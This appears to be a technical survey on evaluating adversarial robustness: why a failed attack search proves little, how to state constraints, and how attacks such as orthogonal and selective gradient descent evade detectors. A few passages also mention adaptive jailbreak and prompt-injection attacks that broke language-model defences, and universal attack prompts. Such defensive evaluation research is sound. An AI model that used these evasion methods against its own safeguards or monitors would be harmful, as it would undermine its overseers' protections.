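# When an attack search finds nothing: joint feasibility, search failure and matched budgets in adaptive robustness evaluations

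## What it means to search for an input that meets several constraints

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for any input that an adversary designs to force an erroneous output, and its examples include malicious files that pass a malware detector and advertisements that get past an ad-blocker.

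Developers respond with defences such as retraining the model, processing inputs before they reach it, or adding a second program to screen them. To test a defence, an evaluator has to attack it, because random testing rarely turns up rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Evaluators therefore run an optimiser, a procedure that improves an input step by step until it causes a failure or the allotted effort runs out. Many of these runs find nothing, and that outcome is hard to interpret.

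### Several constraints on one input

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example by two conditions. Given a classifier f and a natural input x with correct label y, a changed input x′ is adversarial if the distance between x′ and x is small and f(x′) differs from y. The limit on that distance is usually written ε. Under the measure most common for images, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Many papers call ε a perturbation budget, but "perturbation limit" is a safer name because the attacker also has an unrelated budget of effort.

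A detector is a second program, g, that inspects each input and rejects those that look adversarial. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) defines g to be negative for inputs that pass and positive for inputs that are rejected. The attacker now needs one image that stays within ε, fools the classifier and also passes the detector.

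In optimisation theory, the feasible region is the set of inputs that meet every stated constraint, and the constraints are jointly feasible if that set contains at least one input. Each constraint has a violation, a number that is at or below zero exactly when the constraint holds. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2026), which concerns the choice of settings for running machine-learning models, combines the violations into one number by adding up their positive parts, so the total is zero only when every constraint holds.

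A single input must meet all the constraints at once, and there may be no such input even when each constraint can be met separately. *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (Dai and Zhang, 2020) gives a minimal example with two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One constraint requires their sum to be at most 1, and the other requires it to be at least 2. Each is trivial to satisfy alone, but no pair of numbers satisfies both. For the same reason, an attacker who has one image that fools the classifier and another that passes the detector has not shown that any image does both.

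### The search and its budget

The usual optimiser is gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the direction of change that lowers the violation fastest and moves the input a short step that way. Attacks on classifiers normally start from a random point within the perturbation limit and move the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. In practice, the attacker applies gradient descent to a loss function, a score designed as a substitute for the violation because it is easier to reduce in small steps.

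Testing a defence with an existing attack is not enough, because the defence may happen to block that attack and no other. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. If the developers then change the defence, the attack has to take the new version into account.

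Adaptive attacks have become standard practice, but they have not made failed searches trustworthy. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no new defences had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been evaluated this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its developers had claimed. They used well-known tools that the earlier evaluators also had but had not adapted to the specific defence.

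An attacker's search budget is the amount of effort put into the search. It can include optimisation steps, queries to the model, computation, money, working hours and the tuning of the attack itself. These are hard to convert into one another. For example, *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* caps the number of evaluations but notes that each may use different amounts of resources. A small budget makes a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this criticism of language-model defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes). In its tests, attacks that adapted and scaled to the defence fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences.

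### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A successful search returns a witness, a concrete input that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original, reading off the classifier's label and running the detector. If every check passes, the feasible region is not empty, whether the optimiser was well designed or lucky. The proof covers only the constraints as stated. Carlini and colleagues point out that when a defence is claimed to be robust up to a certain distance under one measure, researchers may learn something from an adversarial example under a different measure, but it does not break the claim.

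A null result, in which the search ends without a witness, proves much less. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) name two possible reasons for it. Either the classifier is robust, or the attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist. In terms of constraints, the first means that the region is empty, and the second is a search failure.

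Search failure is common enough to take seriously. Bryniarski and colleagues studied several detectors, including the Honeypot defence, which plants decoy patterns in a classifier so that attacks move towards them and can be detected. The original evaluation reported an attack success rate of 2%. With a different optimiser, the same perturbation limit and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, the rate was 100%. Nearly all of the earlier null results had been search failures. The same team also broke three other previously unbroken detection defences.

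A third explanation, possible even if the region is empty and the search was flawless, is that the constraints do not reflect the real question. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on small pixel changes match real threats poorly, although they defend them as a well-defined exercise. Someone hiding malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. If an evaluator allowed only a handful of changed bytes, the region might really be empty, but the evaluator would learn little about an attacker who is free to rewrite the file. Detectors raise a similar problem because the developer chooses the threshold at which g rejects an input, trading missed attacks against false alarms. A null result at a strict threshold does not carry over to a deployed product that uses a lenient one.

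This asymmetry between success and failure is older than adversarial machine learning. It appears in satisfiability solving, where the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. *On Improving Local Search for Unsatisfiability* (Pereira, Lynce and Prestwich, 2009) describes ordinary local search, which moves from one candidate assignment to a neighbouring one, as returning either a solution or "unknown". It returns "unknown" both when the formula has no solution and when the solver runs out of time before finding one.

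### Two problems that look the same from the right

An artificial example with a single variable, constructed for illustration, shows how a descent can behave identically when a solution exists and when none does. The attacker may choose any x between −1.5 and 1.5 and wants a violation at or below zero. In the first problem the violation is

v(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

and in the second it is v(x) + 0.4. Both curves have two valleys, one on each side of a hump near x = 0.075, and the left valley is the deeper one.

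| | First problem, v(x) | Second problem, v(x) + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the right valley, x ≈ 0.96 | about 0.29 | about 0.69 |
| At x = −1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lowest value on the range, x ≈ −1.04 | about −0.31 | about 0.09 |
| Feasible region | about −1.27 to −0.73 | empty |

Suppose a descent starts at x = 1.4 in each problem. The added 0.4 raises the curve without changing its slope, so with the same step size both descents pass through the same points and stop near x = 0.96. Neither finds a solution, although x = −1 solves the first problem, since the squared term is zero there and 0.3 × (−1) is −0.3.

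The final violations are 0.29 and 0.69, but the smaller value does not show that a solution is near. Multiplying the first violation by three leaves its feasible region unchanged, since a number and its triple have the same sign, but the descent now stops at about 0.88. The solvable problem then has the worse final score.

The point at x = 0.96 is locally infeasible, meaning that it breaks the constraint and no small change reduces the violation. When Ipopt, a solver from the open-source project COIN-OR, stops at such a point, it prints "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." Its documentation says that the solver may merely have got stuck, and suggests another starting point to users who believe a solution exists. Artelys' *Feasibility and infeasibility*, a guide to the commercial solver Knitro, likewise warns that a local solver can stop at such a point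 even when the model is feasible. By contrast, a verdict of "infeasible" from a global solver, which accounts for the whole range, is generally a proof, up to numerical tolerances, according to FICO's *Infeasibility Analysis in the Xpress Optimizer*.

Local descent can show that no solution exists when the problem is convex, roughly when the violation has the shape of a single bowl. *A one-phase interior point method for nonconvex optimization* (2018) proves that in the convex case its local test for infeasibility certifies that the whole problem has no solution. Dai and Zhang's problem with the two incompatible sums is convex. A descent on its violation ends where x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, half a unit short of satisfying either constraint, and no other point has a smaller combined violation. Searches on neural networks lack this guarantee because the problems are generally non-convex. Dai and Zhang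 note that in such problems, feasible points may exist in other regions even after an algorithm has found a place where the violation is locally smallest.

### Restarts, and the proof they cannot replace

The obvious remedy is to restart the search from a different point. With small steps, any search that starts to the left of the hump ends in the left valley, and about 52.5% of the range lies to the left of the hump. A uniformly random start in the first problem therefore finds a solution with probability 0.525. The probability that five independent starts all miss is 0.475⁵, or about 2.4%, and for twenty starts it is less than one in a million.

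Those figures depend on the shape of the curve, which an evaluator of a real model does not know. If only 1% of starts led to the valley with the solution, five restarts would all miss it about 95% of the time, and a hundred would still miss it about 37% of the time. The number of restarts can matter a good deal in evaluations of image classifiers. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a model whose accuracy under attack fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and got 52.9%. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

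Repeated failures are not independent evidence if they share a cause. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) ran a standard attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts against four defences. Measured robustness fell for three of them but remained far above what a differently designed attack revealed. The researchers suggest that whatever misled the search was present across wide areas of the input space, so most restarts ran into the same problem.

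In the second problem every restart fails, however many are run. Each ends at a violation of about 0.69 or about 0.09. After a thousand such results, an evaluator may reasonably suspect that no solution exists, but the record contains only the points that the search visited. A short argument covers the remaining points, and it starts by writing the violation as the sum of two terms, (x² − 1)² and 0.3x + 0.4.

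- From x = −4/3 upwards, neither part is negative, and they are never zero together, because the first vanishes only at −1 and 1 and the second only at −4/3. Their sum is positive.
- Below x = −4/3, the squared part is at least 0.60 and the other part is at least −0.05, so the sum is at least 0.55.

This is a certificate of emptiness, a checkable proof that no input meets the constraints. Verification programs can produce comparable proofs for some neural networks. Such a proof applies only to the constraints as specified. If the evaluator of the first problem had restricted x to the range from 0 to 1.5, that region would also have been empty, and a correct proof of this would not have ruled out an attack by someone who could set x to −1.

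A search can also look for a proof that no solution exists. Pereira and colleagues work on RANGER, a local search program that combines clauses of a logical formula at random, favouring short results, until it derives a contradiction. A contradiction shows that the formula has no solution. If RANGER reaches its time limit first, it returns "unknown", and the formula may still have a solution, or a refutation that the program did not find.

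## Stating the constraints before the search begins

A witness or a certificate of emptiness covers only the stated constraints, so the evaluator should write them down before the attack runs. This prevents anyone from quietly tightening a constraint after the attack succeeds. Loosening a constraint can help diagnose a failed run, but any input found that way solves a different problem.

### A function, a threshold and a tolerance

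Most constraints can be written as c(x) ≤ t + τ, where c maps an input x to a number, the threshold t is the largest acceptable value, and the tolerance τ allows for a small amount of rounding and measurement error. The violation is c(x) − t − τ. Raising t or τ can add inputs to the feasible region but cannot remove any.

Tolerance matters most where two quantities must be equal. Suppose a record of network traffic lists 1,000 bytes, a duration of 3 seconds and a rate of 333.33 bytes per second. The rate is rounded, so with zero tolerance this genuine record breaks the rule that the rate equals bytes divided by duration. With a tolerance of 50, a forged rate of 380 passes, although it is 14% too high. For misclassification, c can be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, with a threshold of zero. A positive tolerance would be a mistake here because it would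 count some inputs that the model still labels correctly as successes.

A detector's threshold is usually set by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it rejects. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors to spot attacks in flows, which are summaries of individual network connections. The threshold for each detector was the score that only 1% of harmless validation flows exceeded. One experiment left port scan attacks out of the training data. XGBoost, a detector built from many decision trees, still scored a port scan above a harmless flow in about 95% of pairs, but only 10% of port scans exceeded the threshold, so the other 90% passed the detector without any perturbation. A threshold that allowed more false positives would have left fewer port scans in the attacker's region.

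The threshold also depends on the traffic used to set it. When Zaro set it on earlier traffic and tested three of the detectors on later traffic, the false-positive rate was between 1.4% and 1.6% instead of the intended 1%. An evaluation should therefore report the threshold and the data used to set it, as well as the intended rate.

Perturbation limits are hard to interpret without their units. Zaro measured changes on a standardised logarithmic scale, where a limit of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature and a limit of 0.5 lets it grow about fivefold. Under the same attack, one of the neural networks detected 90.9% of malicious flows at a limit of 0.2 and 18.7% at 0.5. Zaro treats the larger limit as a stress test rather than a realistic attacker, so only the 90.9% figure is relevant to the threat the study set out to measure.

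### One goal or many

The evaluator also has to decide whether a single input or change must meet several goals. A universal perturbation, for example, is one change that must work on every input the attacker applies it to. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) covers both universal perturbations and the easier problem of finding a separate change for each input.

Suppose one transaction evades a fraud detector only if its amount rises by at least 5, and another only if its amount falls by at least 5. Each transaction can evade the detector, but no single change works for both. Failing to find a universal change is therefore little evidence about whether an attacker could succeed by tailoring the change to each transaction. In tests of language-model safeguards, the equivalent choice is between a separate prompt for each harmful request and one text that must work for all of them.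 An intermediate version requires one text to work on at least 80% of the requests, so the share of requests it works on becomes a constraint with its own threshold.

### Marginal and joint success

A marginal success rate is the share of candidates that meet a particular constraint. The joint success rate is the share that meet all of them. Marginal rates can be high for trivial reasons. Nearly every photograph has a variant that passes the detector, because the unchanged photograph lies within any perturbation limit and normally passes. If the classifier is weak, every photograph may also have a variant that fools it. Both marginal rates can then be close to 100% even if no single variant passes the detector and fools the classifier.

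Marginal rates are more informative when they are measured on the same candidates. If a share a of the candidates fools the classifier and a share b passes the detector, the joint rate lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). For example, if 70 of 100 candidates fool the classifier and 60 pass the detector, at least 30 do both, because only 30 of the 60 that pass can be candidates that fail to fool the classifier. At most 60 do both, which happens when every candidate that passes the detector also fools the classifier.

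| | Do both | Only fool the classifier | Only pass the detector | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Independent constraints | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The product of 70% and 60%, which is 42%, is the share of candidates that meet both constraints only if passing the detector is independent of fooling the classifier. Developers build detectors to make the two conflict, and the product is then too high. The lower bound on the share that meets every constraint also weakens quickly as the number of constraints grows. If 95% of candidates meet each constraint, the bound is 50% with ten constraints and zero with twenty.

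The bounds can give a range for a figure that a publication leaves out. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier attack on a classifier of phishing pages. Of the attack's outputs, 89.4% obeyed the rules for valid records, but only 32.4% both obeyed them and fooled the classifier. The remaining 10.6% of outputs broke the rules, and anywhere from none to all of these could have fooled the classifier, so the total share that fooled it was between 32.4% and 43.0%. The validity rate alone would make the attack look far more successful than it was.

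### Rules that do not match the attacker's situation

The choice of constraints can distort a result, and this is clearest with tabular data. Each input is a row of named features, such as a loan application or a network flow, and the features depend on one another. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint: some features are fixed, others have upper and lower bounds, each has a type such as a whole number or a category, and numerical relations link several features. In a phishing dataset, for example, the host name cannot be longer than the web address that contains it.

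If the evaluator leaves out such rules, the search may return false witnesses, inputs that meet every stated constraint but could not occur. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran two attacks designed for images against a classifier of network traffic. Both moved 100% of their inputs into the target class, but one, HopSkipJumpAttack, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that may hold only 0 or 1. A penalty for distance and invalid values reduced the success rate of both attacks to 0.14%.

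Discarding invalid adversarial examples does not show that no valid ones exist. Silva and colleagues also compute a robustness score out of 100. With invalid examples discounted, the worst-case score across the image attacks, which ignored the constraints, was 73, which their scale labels "robust". With attacks suited to tabular data, it was 13, or "not robust". The image attacks had searched outside the valid region, so they revealed little about what was inside it. Even the tabular attacks respected only types and categories, so some of their outputs may still have broken relations between features.

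Unnecessary rules cause the opposite error, because they can make a region empty by definition. In a bank's marketing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a rule that every student is single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the records, so a few genuine customers break it. An evaluator who enforced the rule would exclude an attacker who really is a married student.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors for sets of rules a program had extracted from the bank's data. They checked how many genuine test records each set accepted, and how many records it rejected after they had altered them to break a known rule.

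| Size of the rule set | Genuine records accepted | Deliberately broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A null result under the largest constraint set would mean little, because that set excludes most real customers. The smallest set lets through nearly all the impossible records, so a witness found under it would need further checking.

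Whether a region is empty because of the model or because of the rules can be hard to tell. Zaro allowed the attacker to change 42 of 82 features and excluded, among others, those that describe the server's replies. An exact search then proved that at least 99.8% of the malicious flows could not evade one of the tree-based detectors at a limit of 0.2. Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that the detector relies heavily on features the attacker was not allowed to change. If so, the proof would not cover an attacker who could provoke different replies from the server.

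An input can obey every written rule and still not correspond to any real object. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) separately checks whether a record obeys the explicit rules, whether it looks plausible beside known data, and whether some real network event could have produced it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried the third kind of check by hand on 11 phishing pages, following their attack's output to edit the web address and the code. They built pages that evaded the classifier in about 55% of cases. In this test, enforcing the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different kinds of links.

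### Do domain constraints remove adversarial examples?

If few altered records are valid, tabular models might be safer than image classifiers, even without an added defence. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, tested this on one dataset of network intrusions and one of phishing pages. Their program started with a large set of possible rules and deleted each one that a real record broke. They chose the most permissive form of rule to give the attacker as much room as possible.

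Sheatsley and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, without enforcing the domain's constraints. Up to 82% of its outputs violated them. A solver then tried to repair each invalid output by changing a few of its features. Many of the repaired records no longer fooled the classifier, and others could not be repaired and were counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, enforcing the constraints restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust.

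Sheatsley and colleagues' results suggested that the apparent protection came partly from the choice of attack. The solver failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing outputs, but it could repair nearly every output of a second attack, which they designed to change one feature at a time. Ben-Tov and colleagues later obtained valid, misclassified records for 87.6% of the phishing examples under the same type of learned rules, compared with the 60% reported earlier. Their attack scaled its steps to each feature's range and altered fewer features during repair. So a good part of the apparent protection was search failure. It is less clear how many of the 87.6% correspond to pages that someone could build, because this type of rule caught only 7.9% of the deliberately broken records in the bank data.

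Zaro's experiment had a similar result for network traffic. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke identities such as the one linking bytes, duration and rate. Recalculating the dependent features after every step fixed this and had no significant effect on detection at the largest limit. One neural network detected 18.7% of flows without the correction and 20.7% with it. Most of the original outputs were false witnesses, but valid ones were about as easy to find. Zaro checked only eight identities, though, and a more interdependent set of rules could have a larger effect.

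### Attacks that respect the relations

Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks on five neural-network designs and four datasets: phishing addresses (URL), loan defaults (LCLD), traffic from hijacked computers (CTU) and the survival of intensive-care patients (WiDS). Of the earlier attacks, LowProFool and BF* ignore relations between features, while CPGD and MOEVA, both from 2021, account for them. The new attack, CAA, runs a fast gradient method first, then the slower MOEVA on the inputs where the first method fails.

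The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for one of the designs, TabTransformer, on the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing pages or rejected loans. An invalid output counts as correctly classified. The last column converts CAA's result into an attack success rate, the share of initially correctly classified inputs for which CAA found a witness.

| Dataset | Domain constraints | No attack | LowProFool | BF* | CPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAA success rate |
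|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 14 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 90.5 |
| LCLD | 10 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 88.6 |
| CTU | 360 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |
| WiDS | 30 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 | 75.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 39.2 |

LowProFool looks harmless in this table, but the scores don't show whether it failed to fool the model or fooled it only with invalid records. Although CPGD includes the relations in its loss, it lowered accuracy by no more than 4.9 percentage points in any of the twenty combinations of model and dataset.

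The 360 constraints behind the CTU row do not by themselves empty the feasible region, since another design, TabNet, fell from 96.1% to zero on the same data under the same constraints. A third design, RLN, kept 94.0% at the standard 100 search iterations. It dropped below 40% with 200 iterations and reached zero with 1,000, so nearly all of that 94.0% had been search failure. TabTransformer still held out at 1,000 iterations, and the experiment does not settle whether any witnesses exist for it.

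A larger perturbation limit exposed further search failures. On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA was 2.2% at a limit of 1 and 7.1% at a limit of 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because any input within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. CAA must therefore have missed witnesses for at least 4.9% of the inputs at the larger limit.

Later work has adopted these methods unevenly. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAA and its gradient component, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA and extracts relations from the data because they are hard to specify by hand. By contrast, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets its attack change every feature and enforces no relations. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five attacks without validity rules and acknowledges that no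 real flow could produce some of the resulting traffic records. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counts 13 studies that cover fixed features, valid formats and relations together.

### Constraints that depend on a fallible judge

Some constraints have no formula, such as the requirement that an altered product review keep its meaning or that altered malware still do its damage. Sheatsley and colleagues faced this problem with network attacks, because datasets do not always include the original traffic that an evaluator would need to replay an altered record. As a substitute, they required each feature to stay within the range observed for that type of attack. However, a record may stay within every range and no longer describe a working attack, and a new attack that works may fall outside them.

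Evaluators of text attacks often have a person or a language model score whether the meaning has survived. The search then only has to produce a text that the judge scores highly enough, and the judge will make mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of texts whose meaning has changed. If a search submits 200 such texts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A search that optimises against the scores can raise the error rate further, because it moves towards texts that the judge overrates. An error rate measured on ordinary texts is therefore likely to understate the rate on texts that an attack produces.

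Wrong rejections lead to false null results. If only one text meets all the real constraints and the judge rejects such texts 20% of the time, even a perfect search will find nothing in one case out of five.

A sensible precaution is to fix the judge and its threshold before the search begins and have someone else check the results. Suppose the judge accepts a witness for 40 of 100 goals and human reviewers confirm 30 of them. The confirmed success rate is then 30%. The reviewers should also read a sample of the rejected candidates for the other 60 goals, because the judge may have wrongly rejected some valid witnesses.

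## Why a search can miss a solution that exists

After writing down the constraints, the evaluator has to turn them into a score that an optimiser can lower, and this step alone can cause a null result. Some scores are lowest at an input that breaks a constraint, so even a perfect optimiser would return that input instead of a solution. With a better score, the optimiser may still undo its progress on one constraint while improving another, or the solutions may fill so little of the space that it never comes near one.

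### Adding the violations together

The usual way to attack a classifier and a detector at once is to minimise c1 + λ·c2, where c1 and c2 are the violations of the two constraints and the positive weight λ sets their relative importance. Bryniarski and colleagues trace this kind of score to early attacks on classifiers, which looked for the smallest change that altered the label. Later attacks on classifiers avoided the weight by fixing the perturbation limit and maximising the classifier's loss within it. They could do this because moving an image back within a limit on pixel changes is easy. No comparably simple operation moves an image to the nearest one that a detector accepts, so attacks on detectors went back to the weighted sum.

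An artificial example with three candidates shows how the sum can fail. Only C meets both constraints.

| Candidate | c1 | c2 | c1 + 0.5·c2 | c1 + c2 | c1 + 2·c2 | Positive parts only, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

C scores lower than A only if λ is above 1.27, and lower than B only if λ is below 0.79. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so even an optimiser that compared all three candidates without error would return A or B, and the search would fail whatever weight the evaluator tried.

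The sum fails because slack on one constraint can offset a violation of the other. The average of A's and B's violations is −0.5 on each constraint, which is lower than C's on both, so no weighting can rank C ahead of both A and B. In a convex problem this would not matter, because an equal blend of A and B would have violations of −0.5 or lower and would itself be a solution. With neural networks this is not guaranteed, and a blend of two failed attacks usually fails too.

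Counting only positive violations, as the combined violation in the introduction does, repairs the score. The new score, max(0, c1) + λ·max(0, c2), is 2λ for A, 2 for B and zero for C, so C has the lowest score for every positive λ. A perfect optimiser of this score finds a solution whenever one exists. Minimising the larger of the two violations also works, since it is 2 for A, 2 for B and −0.2 for C.

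A real optimiser descending the repaired score can still stop at a locally infeasible point, and the choice of λ still affects its path.

### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues call the practical version of this problem perturbation waste. It occurs when one of an input's violations is well below zero while another is still above zero, as with candidate A. For example, an attack on a detector could produce an image that the detector considers entirely harmless but the classifier still labels correctly. The attack has used some of the allowed perturbation to satisfy the detector by more than was needed.

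Tuning λ may help, but the attacker doesn't know the right range in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that a weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does.

Later measurements suggest how this can happen. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. They compared the gradient for fooling the classifier with the gradient for lowering one of the detector's two component scores. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. On unaltered images the median cosine was −0.031, so the two goals barely interfered. On 1,000 images that a standard attack had already pushed into a wrong class, the median was −0.762, and 99.8% of the cosines were negative.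 An attacker who chose λ from the first few steps would not have seen this conflict. The detector's other component did not show the same conflict, with a median cosine of 0.088 on the same attacked images.

A search wastes the most effort when it ignores a constraint altogether. Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, a gradient-free attack, using only the classifier's outputs. With 1,000 queries it cut the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.54%, while the defended system kept 97.62%. The defended system is counted as correct on an input if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector rejects it. At the same perturbation limit, attacks that included the detector's score in a weighted sum cut the defended system's robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4%. Most of the 97.62% was therefore due to search failure. Yun and colleagues reasonably present the SimBA run as a check for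 misleading gradients in the classifier, but a reader who saw only the 97.62% would badly overestimate the detector.

### Working on one objective at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. Selective gradient descent works on one unmet objective at a time instead of minimizing the sum, so no step goes toward an objective that is already met. Until the classifier assigns the attacker's target label, each step lowers only the classifier's loss. After that, each step lowers only the detector's score. If a step on the detector loses the target label, the search returns to the classifier's loss.

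This can lead to a tug-of-war. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, every step on the classifier raises the detector's score and the next step on the detector undoes the progress on the classifier. Orthogonal gradient descent tries to prevent this by removing from each step the part that would disturb the other objective. Let a be the gradient of the objective that the search is working on, and b the gradient of the other one. The search then steps against

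a − (a·b / b·b) b

where a·b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the other objective almost unchanged. A longer step can still change it, because the gradient itself changes along the way.

The paper prints a different formula. Under the usual convention for projections, it subtracts the part of b that lies along a, which leaves a multiple of a. The paper describes the result as orthogonal to the other gradient, which is true of the formula above but not of the printed one. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) repeats the incorrect formula.

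The difference matters to anyone who writes the attack from the formula. The table shows the effect of one descent step with step size 0.1 when a = (3, 1), b = (−1, 1) and both objectives are linear, so that the changes are exact.

| Method | Direction | Change in the chosen objective | Change in the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.20 |
| Correct projection | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
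| Formula as printed | (3.6, 1.2) | −1.2 | +0.24 |

With the correct projection, the search makes a fifth less progress but does not harm the other objective. The printed formula only lengthens the ordinary step, which here increases the harm to that objective.

Even the correct projection stops the search when the gradients are exactly opposed. In that case, a equals −k·b for some positive k. The fraction a·b / b·b is then −k, so the step is −k·b + k·b, which is zero.

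A search can miss a solution even in a problem with one variable. Suppose x must be at least 1 and at most 3, so the violations are 1 − x and x − 3. At x = 0, the first constraint is broken by 1 and the second is met with 3 to spare. The gradients are −1 and 1, so the projected step is zero and orthogonal descent never leaves 0. Selective descent ignores the second constraint, which is already met, and moves to x = 1.

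Attacks on detectors usually begin in a similar position, with an unaltered image that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. The image could move somewhat closer to rejection and still pass the detector, but orthogonal descent is designed to avoid any such movement. The two gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed in an image with thousands of pixel values, but partial opposition still slows the search. At a cosine of −0.762, the projected step is about 65% as long as the original and makes about 42% of the progress with the same step-size setting.

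The step also vanishes when the gradients point in exactly the same direction, even though a step without projection would improve both objectives. PCGrad, a method for training networks on several tasks, avoids this by projecting only when the gradients conflict.

### Four detectors from 2019 to 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the remedies on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The Honeypot defence uses planted decoy patterns. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activity. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a copy that processes a transformed version of the image. SPAM uses a technique from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, to detect unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. The first three protected classifiers of small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and SPAM protected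 a classifier of larger photographs from ImageNet.

The table gives attack success rates at a perturbation limit of 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The percentages in the headings are the detector's false-positive rates.

| Detector | Earlier evaluation | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
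| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| SPAM | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

Each new attack had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. At the more common limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), orthogonal descent succeeded every time against all four detectors at the 5% false-positive rate.

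The increases are large enough to show that the earlier null results were mostly search failures. They do not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding perturbation waste, because the table has no column for a carefully tuned weighted sum. The SPAM comparison is also less direct than the others. The original detector used an ensemble that cannot be attacked with gradient descent, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network trained on the same features.

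Neither remedy was reliably better. Orthogonal descent did much better against the Honeypot defence at the 50% setting, but against Dense Layer Analysis it found fewer than half as many witnesses as selective descent. An evaluator who had run only orthogonal descent, the more sophisticated method, against Dense Layer Analysis would have reported a success rate of 37.4% and missed most of the remaining weakness. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying the attack blindly, saying that it is not the only way to eliminate perturbation waste and may be the wrong way for future defences.

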